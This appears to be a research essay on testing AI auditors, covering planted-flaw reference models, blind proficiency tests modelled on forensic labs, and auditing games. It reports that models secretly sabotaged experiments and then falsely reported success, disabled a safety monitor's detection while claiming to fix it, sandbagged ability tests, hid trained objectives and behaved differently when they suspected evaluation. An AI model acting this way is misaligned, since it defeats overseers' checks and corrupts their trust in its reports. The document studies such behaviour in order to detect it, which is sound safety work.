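These findings weaken the case for relying on auditing games, in which auditors examine a model without knowing what, if anything, its builders planted. A successful game shows that the auditors can find the flaws someone chose to plant. To conclude that they would also find natural flaws, you have to assume that those are no harder to find, and the evidence gives little support for that. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among the limitations of AuditBench, noting that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models in which a flaw emerges more diffusely.

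The best reply is that failures on reference models are still informative. If a suite can't find a flaw that someone planted, with a known trigger and a high rate of occurrence, its makers can hardly claim that it detects that flaw in general.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a suite is equally likely to be good or bad at finding natural flaws. A good suite catches a certain planted model 95% of the time. A bad suite also catches it 80% of the time, because the planted flaw is easy to find. After a catch, the probability that the suite is good is

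0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%,

so it has barely moved from 50%. After a miss, it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%.

Ten catches in a row would raise the probability to about 85% if they were independent. But reference models built the same way have the same traces, so ten catches would raise it by less.

A miss on a reference model refutes a suite's certificate only if the model shows the behaviour when tested and the flaw is no harder to find than those the certificate covers. The first condition was uncertain for six of the AuditBench models that Kane's group screened. AuditBench's models were also given extra training not to confess. An ordinary model with the same flaw might admit it when asked, so a suite that misses the trained model may still catch the ordinary one. The miss would refute a claim to detect every model with the flaw, but not a claim limited to models that don't conceal it.

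Auditing games are therefore better for rejecting suites than for approving them. Certifiers can require a suite to pass tests on planted models first, but they need other evidence before assuming that the sensitivity measured there carries over to ordinary models.

### Using several training methods

A set of reference models that covers several training methods for each property can provide some evidence of whether results carry over to ordinary models. Testers should report sensitivity separately for each method, because an average can hide a method on which the suite fails. If a suite detects the property in 29 of 29 models trained on documents and 15 of 29 trained on demonstrations, its overall sensitivity is 76%, but its sensitivity is 100% for the first group and 52% for the second.

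Testers could also keep one training method out of the suite's development and use it only in the final test. For example, the makers might tune the suite on models trained on documents and demonstrations, and the testers might then run it on models that learned the behaviour by imitating another model. If sensitivity drops sharply, it will probably drop on natural flaws too. If it doesn't, the suite has at least worked on models trained in one way that its makers didn't prepare for.

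Supporting a claim of 90% sensitivity for each of four methods of planting flaws takes at least 4 × 29 = 116 flawed models, even if all of them are independent. Testing with several methods can't rule out a difference from ordinary models that all planted models share, since in every case someone chose a behaviour and trained the model to show it.

### Natural flaws as reference cases

Flaws that nobody planted do not have this problem. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied one such flaw in *Gemma Needs Help*. Google's Gemma models write as if in distress when users keep rejecting their answers. The researchers gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles, rejected each answer, and had a language model score the frustration in every reply from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5 in more than 70% of cases. The rate was below 1% for models outside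 the Gemma and Gemini families.

Gemma's distress is a useful case because the flaw seems to have come from broad training. Gemma expressed about as much distress as two comparable models, Qwen and OLMo, before chat training, which then increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Repeated rejection also acts as a natural trigger. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a suite of single questions would miss most of the behaviour.

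Qwen and OLMo can serve as negative controls, although they differ from Gemma in many other ways. A closer control is the version of Gemma that Soligo and colleagues trained on 280 pairs of calm and distressed replies. This training reduced high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3% in their tests. But because this control was itself narrowly fine-tuned, a suite that separates the two versions of Gemma might be detecting traces of the fine-tuning.

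The second case is Qwen's false claims to have run code, a behaviour that no one is known to have planted. It was found by the automated search described in *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour.

Kane and colleagues tried the same auditing method on planted and natural flaws. The method trains a small share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a behaviour, which a model that already has the tendency should learn faster. It separated the seven AuditBench models that had passed their screening from ordinary Qwen, and it separated Gemma from Qwen and OLMo on distress. In the Qwen model with the natural flaw, training 5% of the trainable weights produced 64% of the effect of full training for false claims about code, but 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

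This is encouraging, because results on planted models correctly suggested that the method would work on natural ones. But two natural flaws are far too few for a commutability test. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so two cases can't show how much ordinary models scatter around the line. They also don't support a strong claim about sensitivity, since catching both flaws shows only that sensitivity is at least about 22%, with 95% confidence.

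### Why natural references are scarce and uncertain

A natural reference needs a known flaw, a measured rate and a model that testers can keep using. Developers have good reason to fix the serious flaws they find, and they can change or withdraw a model they host. Gemma and Qwen are useful partly because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. A catalogue like *WeirdChat* could supply many more candidates, but finding prompts that trigger a behaviour doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, so someone would still have to measure the rate for each candidate.

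The known flaws are also a biased sample, because existing methods were able to find them. A suite that sends prompts will probably do well on flaws discovered by sending prompts. That success is only weak evidence that the suite would catch flaws no prompt search has found, which worry auditors most. Testers can reduce this bias by looking for flaws that were discovered in other ways, such as through user complaints.

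The labels are also less certain than those for planted models, whose builders at least know what the training was meant to do. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that for natural misalignment, the truth is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. In the Gemma study, a second language model rescored 260 replies, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the first model's. That is good agreement, but a one-point difference can move a reply across the cut-off of 5. Soligo and colleagues also say that some negative emotion may be appropriate under hostile treatment, so people could disagree about which models have a flaw even if the grader were perfectly reliable.

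False claims about running code are easier to label because the harness's record shows whether each claim is true. The remaining uncertainty is about how often models make them, which depends on the prompts, and whether the control models are really free of the behaviour.

For now, testers can get most of their numbers from models with planted flaws and use natural flaws to check them. If a suite catches nearly all the models with planted flaws but misses a natural flaw such as Gemma's distress in long conversations, the certificate shouldn't extend the first result to ordinary models.

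Reference models that fail a commutability test still have uses. *Behind the scenes of EQA* (Buchta, De la Salle and colleagues, 2025), an article on outside quality checks for medical laboratories, explains that laboratories can't directly compare results on non-commutable samples with results on patients. They can still use such samples to check that a procedure is stable over time, and some laboratories use them to compare instruments of the same type. Similarly, evaluators can use a planted model that is unusually easy to catch to detect that a harness has broken since last month, or that two teams have set up the same suite differently.

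## Designing a blind proficiency test

A suite that catches planted flaws when its makers run it may still miss them when another team runs it, so the certifier also needs to give that team a proficiency test. The team can be told which cases are tests (a declared test) or not (a blind test).

A team facing a declared test might assign its most experienced member, run each item five times instead of once, and have two people read every transcript. Its score would then reflect its best work, which may be much better than the work its clients usually get.

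### Evidence from drug-testing laboratories

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a national study from 1977 in which laboratories received some samples as declared tests and others disguised as routine submissions. The laboratories had higher rates of both false negatives and false positives on the disguised samples than on the declared ones.

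The US Centers for Disease Control later ran a blind study of 13 laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985, *Crisis in Drug Testing*). Individual laboratories missed barbiturates in 11% to 94% of the samples that contained them, and cocaine in 0% to 100%. False positives were generally rarer, but the worst laboratory reported methadone in 66% of the samples without it. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories take more care with samples they know to be tests.

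Reported results were much better in declared tests. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a usual accuracy of 90% to 95% among about 350 laboratories in one voluntary programme, and 94.9% among 465 in another. These figures aren't directly comparable with the CDC's, because the laboratories and samples were different and volunteers may be better than average. Overall accuracy can also be high despite missed drugs if few of the samples contain any.

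To isolate the effect of blindness, an organiser has to use similar samples in declared and blind tests. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) did this in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sending fifty commercial laboratories both drug-free urine and urine with added drugs, some of it declared and some blind. An AI certifier could do the same with similar reference models. If a team caught 19 of 20 flawed models in declared tests and 13 of 20 in blind ones, the drop would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 23 points. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI evaluators, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

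### Blind cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has added blind cases to its ordinary work since 2015. Its Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, prepares and submits them. For a drink-driving case, staff buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the supplier's label, invent a driver and send the kit through the police property room. Several officers let the division submit requests in their names. The division tells them about each case afterwards, so that they don't reveal the test if an analyst calls with a question. By 2018, the target for each section was 5% of its monthly casework.

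Hundl and colleagues report that analysts had completed 901 cases by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were taking part in a check. The other 861 were meant to be secret, but analysts recognised 51 of them, or about 6%, as tests. In the section that identifies seized drugs, analysts recognised 31 of 284, or 11%.

These results show that a busy laboratory can run blind tests for years without its staff noticing most of them. The laboratory did not also give its analysts the same cases as declared tests, so the results are not evidence that blindness changes performance.

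A "satisfactory" result can also include many inconclusive answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 cases in which examiners decided whether pairs of bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never wrongly matched or wrongly excluded a pair, but they called 119 of 386 matching pairs (31%) and 106 of 143 non-matching pairs (74%) inconclusive. Overall, 225 of 529 pairs (42.5%) were inconclusive. The published figure is 40.3% because its total includes 29 items that were unfit for comparison.

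Neuman and colleagues accept an inconclusive answer if the marks are too poor to support a decision, and the organisers had deliberately made some items difficult. But an AI evaluator could avoid ever being wrong by answering "inconclusive" about every model. The organiser of an AI test should decide beforehand which cases justify that answer, and report how often evaluators give it separately from their errors.

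Blind cases can also reveal faults outside the analysis. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box that asked for fingerprint processing, and the laboratory then added a third check. A declared test that arrives with its own paperwork would probably not have revealed this mistake. Similarly, an AI evaluator might test the wrong version of a model because nobody compared the client's request with the file.

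### Preparing the cases

AI evaluators have no established procedure for blind tests. The following steps adapt the laboratories' practice.

The organiser starts by separating the people who know the answers from the people who deal with the evaluators:

| Role | Knows which cases are tests | Knows the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model builder and second laboratory | Yes | Yes, but not the code names |
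| Key holder | Yes | Yes |
| Case handler, who deals with the evaluators | Yes | No |
| Contact at the AI developer, in a blind test | Yes | No, unless the developer built the case |
| Evaluators and their managers | In a declared test only | No |

A case handler who knew the answers might reveal them without meaning to, for example by taking questions about the flawed models more seriously. Houston doesn't always separate these roles. Managers in its firearms section create the evidence, decide the expected result and review the examiners' answers, so they could be lenient with their own staff.

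The key lists each model's code name, checksum and assigned value. The Houston organisers also needed to track their test items, so they marked the bullets with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. In 12 comparisons the marks were missing or had rubbed off, so the organisers could no longer tell what the right answer was.

Analysts in Houston recognised test cases by small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Several blood kits had consecutive case numbers. One gun came from the laboratory's own reference collection, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. Reference models have similar giveaways. A system prompt that introduces the model as PRISM-4 would identify it as an AuditBench model. A separate adapter file or a habit of inventing the user's next message might also give it away. The organiser could ask people outside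 the test to sort a mixed batch into tests and ordinary cases. If they do clearly better than chance, the tests need to be better disguised.

Houston rewards analysts with a gift card for spotting a blind case and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts must explain why they suspected a case, and the Quality Division uses their reasons to improve the next ones. Hundl and colleagues write that the reward also made analysts "hyperaware" of the programme. Analysts who suspect a test in every case may be more careful with all of them, which is good for clients but makes it harder to measure how they would work without that suspicion. After evaluators submit their findings, the organiser of an AI test could simply ask which cases they suspected and report those separately.

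### Choosing the numbers

Evaluators should not know how many of the models are flawed. If a team knows that five of ten are flawed, it can pass the remaining models without examining them once it has found five, and it knows to keep looking if it has found only four.

Suppose a certifier holds a team to the same limits as the suite in the example claim. The test then needs 29 flawed models and 59 clean ones, with no errors allowed. The organiser could shuffle 30 flawed and 60 clean models and hand them out in nine rounds of ten. A typical round would have two to five flawed models, but a round could have none, so the team couldn't work out the answers by counting.

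Ninety full audits at three working days each would take one team more than a year, so a certifier may have to accept a smaller test and a weaker claim. For example, a team that catches all 10 flawed models and raises no alarm on 15 clean ones has shown a sensitivity of at least 74% and a false alarm rate of at most 18%, assuming the cases are independent.

Results can also build up over time. US clinical laboratories usually receive five proficiency samples per test, three times a year, according to *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which enforces the federal rules for these laboratories. Spreading cases out in this way would also show whether an AI evaluator's work gets worse after a few key staff leave.

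### Time, access and outside help

CMS requires clinical laboratories to test a declared proficiency sample as they would a patient's sample, with the usual staff, equipment and number of repeat tests. An AI evaluator would likewise use its usual reviewers, number of attempts per item and level of access to the model. If clients normally let the evaluator send prompts but not inspect the weights, it should have the same access during the test.

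Time limits should also match those of ordinary work. Kalkar and colleagues point out that AI developers have demanded very short turnaround times from outside evaluators. If a team normally has five days, a test that allows a month shows what the team could do under better conditions. An organiser who wants to know whether the deadline causes misses can give similar cases under both limits.

US clinical laboratories may never send a proficiency sample to another laboratory, even if they routinely send patients' samples there for confirmation. They also may not discuss results with another laboratory before the deadline. Without these rules, a weak laboratory could send its samples to a better one and report the answers as its own. Two mediocre laboratories could also compare results and repeat any test on which they disagreed, and the organiser might take their close agreement as evidence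 that both were reliable.

If a laboratory sends its test samples to another laboratory, CMS can revoke its certificate and bar its owner from running any laboratory for two years. An older version of the regulation, *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, required revocation for at least a year if the referral was intentional. The later text reproduced by FindLaw says that the certificate "may" be revoked. In 2012, Ohio State University's medical centre reported that it had sent test samples to another laboratory inadvertently, and CMS still moved to revoke its certificate, according to The Dark Report (2012).

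A declared test of AI evaluators should similarly ban each team from showing the test models, their outputs or its own findings to another evaluator before the deadline. A team that normally hires a specialist for difficult transcripts could instead report that it would refer the case, as CMS lets laboratories do. The organiser should allow the team's usual grader even if it is another company's language model, because the grader is part of the method under test.

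The organiser of a blind test cannot tell evaluators not to share a particular case without revealing that it is a test. The evaluators will use whatever outside help they normally use, and the result will reflect the work of the team and its helpers together. The organiser can ask afterwards who saw the case. It should also avoid sending the same model to several teams at once, because teams that discussed their work would discover the duplicate.

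### Sealing the answers and opening the key

Before the test, the organiser should write down what counts as a correct finding and how it will treat late, partial and inconclusive answers. After a joint testing exercise by government AI safety institutes, a report from Singapore's institute suggested registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. In a proficiency test, setting these rules in advance prevents arguments about whether an answer such as "the model seemed overconfident about code" counts as finding that the model falsely claimed to have run code.

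The key holder also needs to prove that nobody changed the key later. One way is to publish its checksum before the test and the key afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. But with ten models there are only 1,024 possible lists of flawed and clean ones, so an evaluator that knew the key's format could compute the checksum of each list and find the right one. Adding a long random string to the key prevents this. In a blind programme, evaluators might infer from a new checksum that a test was coming, so the key holder could publish one every month whether or not there was a test.

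Evaluators commit to their answers by submitting a dated report that they can't change. The answer key should stay secret until every team has submitted, or a team that finishes early could share the correct answers with teams still working.

An evaluator that finds a dangerous flaw during a blind test may warn its client, a regulator or the public. The contact at the developer must so be able to reach the key holder quickly and stop a false alarm. The organiser should count the attempted warning as a correct finding.

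Organisers should check the case again before they record an error. In Houston, an analyst reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. For AI, a second laboratory could measure the reference model without knowing what the evaluation teams had reported. If the model no longer showed the planted behaviour, the organisers would drop the case for every team.

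### The proposal to test AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that AI evaluators take independent proficiency tests similar to those for forensic laboratories. The tests would follow ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisations that run such tests. Where feasible, the organisers would place simulated cases in routine work, so that evaluators wouldn't know which cases were tests. The aim is to find out whether the skill evaluators show in a test carries over into ordinary practice.

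The proposal doesn't specify how to build the simulated cases, how many an evaluator would need or how to deliver them without the evaluator noticing. These problems are harder for AI than for forensics. Houston's drug section handles about 600 cases a month, so 30 blind ones don't stand out. Suppose an AI evaluator examines eight models a year for three developers. At Houston's rate of 5%, it would receive one blind case every two and a half years. Even if every blind case were a flawed model, collecting 29 would take more than 70 years.

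The evaluator would also probably have followed each client's model through development, spoken to the staff and read the documentation, so it would wonder about a model with no known history. Close access makes disguise even harder. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their companies with access like an employee's. Such evaluators might be able to look up how a suspicious model was trained.

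### Options for an evaluator with few clients

The following three designs are options for getting around these problems. There are no published results for any of them with AI evaluators.

A developer that already sends an evaluator several checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) could disguise a test by including one with a planted flaw. All the checkpoints would need neutral names. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests arbitrary identifiers for model versions, which let evaluators tell versions apart without learning how a developer built them.

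Giving the evaluator a deliberately flawed checkpoint tests the whole job, from setting up the harness to writing the report. Of the options, it also depends most on the developer, which has to build the checkpoint or let someone else do so. A developer that wants its evaluator to stay accredited might warn the evaluator about the test. The certifier could reduce this risk by choosing the flaw and the date and telling as few of the developer's staff as possible. An evaluator with access to the weights may also notice that one checkpoint differs unusually from the others, so the clean checkpoints should go through comparable training.

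**Substituted transcripts.** An evaluation of even one model may produce thousands of transcripts. If a team has 5,000 to review, the organiser could replace 50 with transcripts of known misbehaviour and another 50 with transcripts that look suspicious but are harmless. One evaluation would then provide 100 test cases.

These cases test the graders and the human reviewers but not the harness or the choice of prompts. A team could catch all 50 bad transcripts and still miss a flawed model because the team's prompts never trigger the flaw. A certificate should therefore report the result as sensitivity to bad transcripts, not to flawed models. Someone also has to restore and review the 100 original transcripts before the team reports on the real model.

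When an AI agent works on a computer, the harness records its commands, the files it opens and its network connections. The organiser could add a few lines to one log to show the agent opening the answer file for its task. This would test whether evaluators check the logs or rely on the agent's own summary.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which an AI agent objected to an experiment it had to carry out. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so the experiment had no effect, and then reported that the run had completed successfully. An evaluator who read only that report would have missed the sabotage.

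A seeded log must be consistent with the times, file sizes and later actions in the rest of the record. The organiser must also keep the original log and restore it before the evaluation ends. Otherwise the evaluators could publish a false accusation against a real model.

Transcripts and logs could supply most of the blind cases because they are numerous and easy to obtain. Declared tests on whole models, with an occasional disguised checkpoint, could cover the parts of the job that transcripts and logs don't test.

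### Whether the evaluator, the model or the developer is blind

People use "blind" for three separate conditions in AI evaluation. An evaluator is blind if it doesn't know which cases are tests of its own work. A model is blind if it can't distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use. A developer is blind if it can't see the evaluator's prompts. Even if the evaluator doesn't know a case is a test, the model may detect from the prompt that the situation is artificial.

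Lynch and colleagues looked for signs of this in their sabotage scenario, which they ran 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 runs that it might be in an evaluation, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5, and each of the other models did so in at most 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of its other 8, so there was no clear link between voicing suspicion and sabotage. But the numbers are small, and Lynch and colleagues caution that a model's silence is far from enough to rule out that it recognised the test.

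Evaluation awareness can make a proficiency test unfair. Suppose a reference model falsely claims to have run code in 68% of ordinary conversations, but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If the prompts look artificial, the evaluator will see almost no false claims and may pass the model. This would count as a miss under the answer key, even though the reviewers read every reply correctly. The prompts would have caused the miss, so the fault would lie with the suite if its makers supplied them, or with the evaluator if its team wrote them.

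If an evaluator misses the behaviour, the organiser can look for the cause by rerunning the evaluator's prompts on the reference model and measuring how often the behaviour appears. If it rarely appears, reading the transcripts more carefully would not have helped. Substituted transcripts avoid this problem because they already contain the misbehaviour.

Hiding the prompts from the developer protects the suite. Bucknall and colleagues explain that if the developer sees or logs prompts, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well on them without being safer or more capable in general. Some prompts, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous to share. Developers want to keep their weights secret because training a leading model is expensive and a stolen copy could be misused. Bucknall and colleagues call this conflict the mutual privacy problem.

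### The double-blind pilot with Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to keep both sets of secrets, which Google DeepMind and four partners announced in August 2026. In the pilot, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models.

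The evaluation ran inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose hardware encrypts data in memory. Google supplied the model, AVERI supplied unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks, and the Singapore institute supplied its own prompts. Software from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, managed the approvals and ran the code. As OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tried the software in 2024, but with an old public model, GPT-2, and a public dataset.

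*Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the pilot, presents it as a way to keep prompts and weights confidential. In medicine, "double-blind" usually means neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real treatment. In the pilot, both evaluators knew they were evaluating a Gemini model. They had no flawed and clean versions to tell apart, and no answer key to check their findings against. The pilot therefore couldn't show how often either evaluator misses a flaw or raises a false alarm. Gemini wasn't blind either, because it still had to read the prompts.

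Keeping the prompts and responses secret from the developer also prevents it from pointing out a wrong answer key or a faulty grader. Someone else, such as an auditor both sides trust, would have to check the answer key and the grader.

An organiser could turn the same set-up into a proficiency test by placing several versions of a model in the enclave under code names, some with planted flaws. The evaluators would run their own prompts and report which versions they thought were flawed. The enclave would keep them from inspecting the weights for traces of fine-tuning, and their prompts would stay secret so that they could be used again. The test would be blind only if the evaluators routinely received several versions of a model this way and took the test for ordinary work.

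## What blind audits of planted models have found

Nobody appears to have published a blind proficiency test of AI evaluators. The nearest thing is a handful of auditing games.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly tried to get high scores from its reward model, an AI that imitates human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The builders invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku about them, mostly through invented documents, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited mistakes it hadn't been trained to exploit, so it had probably learned the general aim of getting high scores. The builders also trained it never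 to admit this aim.

Four teams of researchers investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what it was or how the builders had trained it. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other bad behaviours with the same cause. Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 mistakes. A single researcher on the best team found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes.

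The fourth team failed, and it was the only one without access to the training data. This is weak statistical evidence that the access mattered, because if one of four equally good teams fails by bad luck, there is a one in four chance that it will be that team. The teams also had different levels of access to the model itself. The other three teams' methods are better evidence, because each team found the small set of training documents from which Haiku had learned about the mistakes. They could then read the full list there, or ask Haiku for everything it had learned about the subject.

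Anthropic cautions that a real flaw may not be traceable to a small set of documents. The auditing game also didn't include a model without a planted flaw, so its results can't show how often these teams would wrongly report a flaw in one.

### Automated auditors

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but researchers can run an AI agent repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that Anthropic built for different auditing tasks.

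The first agent investigated the same Haiku model as the four teams, with tools for chatting with it, searching its training data and inspecting its internal workings. It solved the game in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may be too high.

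The second agent received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This task is easier than a blind audit because the agent was told what to look for.

The third agent had no particular target and held hundreds of conversations in parallel. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced and decide which ones mattered.

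Anyone can now repeat a version of the Haiku game with a December 2025 open-source replication of the model, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Like other public models, the replication is more useful for developing methods than for blind tests.

### Anthropic's audit of open saboteurs

Before it releases a model, Anthropic audits it for signs that it might act against its developers or users. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of this audit on three saboteurs and two benign models. All five came from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

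| Model | What the builders trained it on | Auditor's estimate that it was a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 Internal | Internal knowledge about Anthropic | Below 50% |
| Claude Constitution | The same, plus documents derived from Claude's constitution, a statement of its intended values | Below 50% |
| CC + Q&A Sabotage | The same internal knowledge, plus examples of subtle sabotage in coding and in answers to questions | Above 97% |
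| Synth docs + CC Sabotage | The same internal knowledge, plus examples of subtle sabotage in coding and documents describing the sabotage | Above 97% |
| CC Egregious Sabotage | The same internal knowledge, plus examples of blatant sabotage in coding | Above 97% |

The saboteurs deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when they worked for Anthropic, and mostly behaved normally elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues call them "overt" because the builders did not train them to evade an audit.

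An automated agent called Petri first held test conversations with all five models, using the settings of a real audit, and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models from Petri's reports and transcripts, and he judged all five correctly.

Petri's summaries and average scores revealed only the blatant saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in the transcripts, and Petri had almost always flagged it there. But the overall report omitted it, and a few very bad transcripts barely changed an average over thousands. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the service was fixed.

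The benign models made the audit harder because both misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, and one gave a false report while acting as a monitor. If they had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, Petri's average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs, and the experiment would have suggested that Anthropic didn't need a human auditor.

In other ways the audit was easy. The sabotage spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Petri more chances to trigger it. Petri could also read the models' private reasoning and write the first words of their replies, and some models' outputs then stated their goal outright. One model's reasoning included a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that it was in a test. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that such statements may be a side effect of how they trained the saboteurs. The audit probably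 didn't depend on these statements, because Bowman also found acts of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

A saboteur would be much harder to catch if it did only slightly poor work, since each failure would look like an honest mistake, or if it behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Treutlein and colleagues recommend training both kinds for future audits. None of the posts that Anthropic lists up to July 2026 has a title that mentions such an audit.

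### The UK game on deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two games that the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside collaborators. For each game, one team built five models, of which two deliberately underperformed on some tests of ability (sandbagging) and three were benign. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the evidence.

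The first game was a trial with simple models and a limit of 40 person-hours. The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

The builders made the models for the final game much harder to judge. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours with the same models and could also train them. They did not learn their results in between. Their estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging were as follows:

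| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the auditors were right only about Oak. They wrote that they were confident Cedar was the only model fit for deployment, but Cedar was one of the two models that were sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct verdicts on average. After phase two, the auditors were right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak.

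The most instructive false alarm was Yew, a copy of a small model that the auditors had for comparison and knew to be benign. The builders had only added layers that do nothing, so that Yew looked larger. The auditors expected it to outperform the small model, and when it didn't, they read its ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging. An evaluator could make the same error with any model that is weaker than its size suggests.

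The builders had planted harmless oddities in the other two benign models to confuse the auditors. Maple, for instance, sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The benign models in the trial had no such oddities, which is probably one reason the auditors raised no false alarms there.

The scoring rules may have made the estimates more extreme. To win, the auditors had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%. A team that was 70% sure a model was sandbagging gained nothing by reporting 70%, and Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates.

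### Which kinds of access helped

Success in the Haiku game depended on access to training data, for both the automated investigator and the human teams. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the key to winning was searching the training data by meaning and using a set of tools to inspect the model's internals.

In the UK game, the auditors were able to reach their verdict on Cedar because they were allowed to train the models. They trained each model they examined on one correct worked example of a task and measured how much its score improved. Cedar's scores rose so much on several tasks that the auditors became almost certain it had been holding back. The same method helped them clear Maple.

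But training can also improve a benign model. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of science questions, so the auditors kept suspecting it. They ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train Oak on the hacking tasks where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on those tasks after the game, and it gained about 35 points. They think this would have convinced the auditors, but warn that a method that works once everyone knows the answer might not have worked during the game.

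More access to a model doesn't always help automated auditors. In the AuditBench experiments, the most successful tool only sent text to the model and read the replies. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or alter a model's activations. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. One of the five, which pushes activations towards honesty, lowered the success rate across all the models from 35.5% to 22.3%.

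Part of the explanation is that auditors don't always use the evidence they have. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat. It also followed false leads, and sometimes saw the planted behaviour without recognising it as the answer. People made similar mistakes in the UK game. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, had correctly indicated deception in Cedar during phase one, but the auditors gave it little weight because they couldn't tell whether it was measuring the right thing. In Petri's reports on the two subtler saboteurs, the summary left out evidence that was in the transcripts. An organiser looking for the cause of a miss should therefore ask for the full record as well as the verdict.

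People did better than agents in the Haiku game and the saboteur audit, but the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. AuditBench's investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Agents built on newer models may do considerably better, but that would need testing.

### What small panels prove

The formula for choosing the number of reference models for a suite also applies to auditors. If auditors detect three planted models out of three, the 95% lower limit on their sensitivity is 0.05^(1/3), or 37%. If they raise no false alarms on two clean models, the 95% upper limit on their false alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%.

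| Exercise | Flawed models caught | Sensitivity (95% limit) | Clean models flagged | False alarm rate (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt saboteurs | 3 of 3 | At least 37% | 0 of 2 | At most 78% |
| UK game, trial | 1 of 2 | At least 3% | 0 of 3 | At most 63% |
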